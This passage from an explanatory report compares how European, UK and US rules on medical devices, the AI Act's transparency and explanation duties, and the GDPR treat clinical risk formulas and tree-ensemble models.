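Either kind of model can discriminate even when race is not an input. The commercial score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied didn't use race, but it disadvantaged Black patients because it predicted cost. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a score, but a search for tools that use race would miss it, and a hospital could discover the problem only by auditing the score's results.

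### European device law and the AI Act

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, like the American rules, classifies risk software by its purpose. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks compliance with the law. Either a formula or an ensemble would normally be in class IIa or above if it helped a doctor decide whether to prescribe a drug. Hospitals that make software only for their own use are exempt from most of these requirements under certain conditions.

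The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds further duties for high-risk AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, including sorting emergency patients by urgency and deciding who is eligible for public services such as health care.

Article 13 is the provision people are most likely to cite as requiring readable models. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and, where relevant, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe, "where applicable", features that help to explain the output, which suggests that the legislators expected some high-risk systems to lack such features. Interpreting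 the output is a weaker requirement than following the model, since a user can interpret a calibrated risk of 12% without knowing how the trees produced it.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide not to use it. Under the article, the available interpretation tools and methods, which could include SHAP, are a factor to consider. An ensemble can meet these requirements if its developer provides suitable instructions and its users have the time and authority to reject a prediction.

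Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the role of the system and "the main elements of the decision taken", but does not have to provide a copy of the model. A patient could use this right if a system wrongly gave them low priority in an emergency department. Article 86 does not cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so it excludes many clinical risk models.

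In 2026, the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The right in Article 86 will probably have little effect before December 2027, because it depends on which systems count as high-risk.

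Some formulas may fall outside the AI Act. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that describe some established methods, including linear and logistic regression, as outside this definition when they do no more than basic data processing. The guidelines are not binding, and it is unclear whether they would exclude a logistic regression fitted to patient data to guide treatment. A tree ensemble is clearly machine learning, so its developer could not make a similar argument. This is the only place in these rules where choosing a regression might remove a whole set of duties, and the developer would still have to comply with the Medical Device Regulation.

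### The European right to an explanation of automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a decision about them entirely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22 in February 2025.

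In the case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which then refused to explain the assessment adequately. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her personal data the assessment had used and how.

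The Court added that sending someone a complex mathematical formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. A detailed description of every step in the calculation is not enough either. The Court suggested that a company might instead explain how much the result would have changed if some of the person's data had been different. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person can see.

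Both kinds of model can provide the sort of explanation the Court suggested, so this ruling doesn't favour formulas as one might expect. A hospital that printed all 19 coefficients of a PREVENT equation for a patient would probably not comply. For the 60-year-old diabetic patient in the earlier examples, not having diabetes would lower the risk from 25% to 12% in the invented formula and to 10% in the toy model with three trees. Software can find either figure by running the model again.

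The ruling will often not apply to risk scores, because a doctor usually makes the final decision. But the Court had already ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A hospital might therefore owe patients an explanation if it used a score to enrol them automatically in a care programme, or if its doctors nearly always followed the score.

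### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats software that calculates a patient's risk as a medical device, which is why it dealt with the QRISK2 fault. The device rules in Great Britain still follow older European law and put much decision software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can declare that their own products comply. The MHRA plans to move some of this software into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale. In 2024, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published joint transparency principles for devices that use machine learning, which encourage developers to share information about a model's performance, its limits and, when available, its logic. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes national clinical guidelines,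 recommends QRISK3 by name for estimating heart risk. This advice covers one tested tool, and doctors can depart from it when they have good reason. In its standards for digital health products, which cover both AI and simpler software, NICE asks for more evidence as the risk to patients rises.

### Where a formula lowers the cost of compliance

No binding rule in these three jurisdictions requires a formula or bans a tree ensemble. Only guidance documents mention types of model. The FDA lists machine learning among acceptable methods, and the European Commission suggests that some regressions may fall outside the AI Act.

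A developer who chooses a formula can save money on documents and reviews. The equation can provide most of the algorithm's description, and a published paper can provide the rest of what the FDA recommends for independent review. The software can show how much each input contributes to a patient's risk without a separate explanation method, so the developer doesn't have to test whether such a method is reliable. Plans for updates can also be shorter. These savings are largest for long-term predictions from a short list of inputs, where the FDA may not enforce the device rules.

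The formula saves much less on clinical evidence, which is often the expensive part. A developer seeking clearance for a sepsis alarm has to test it on patients at several hospitals, whether the alarm uses a formula or a tree ensemble. A European notified body will also want evidence that either model works for its intended purpose. The savings disappear almost completely if the developer keeps the formula secret, because the developer must then write the same descriptions as for an ensemble.
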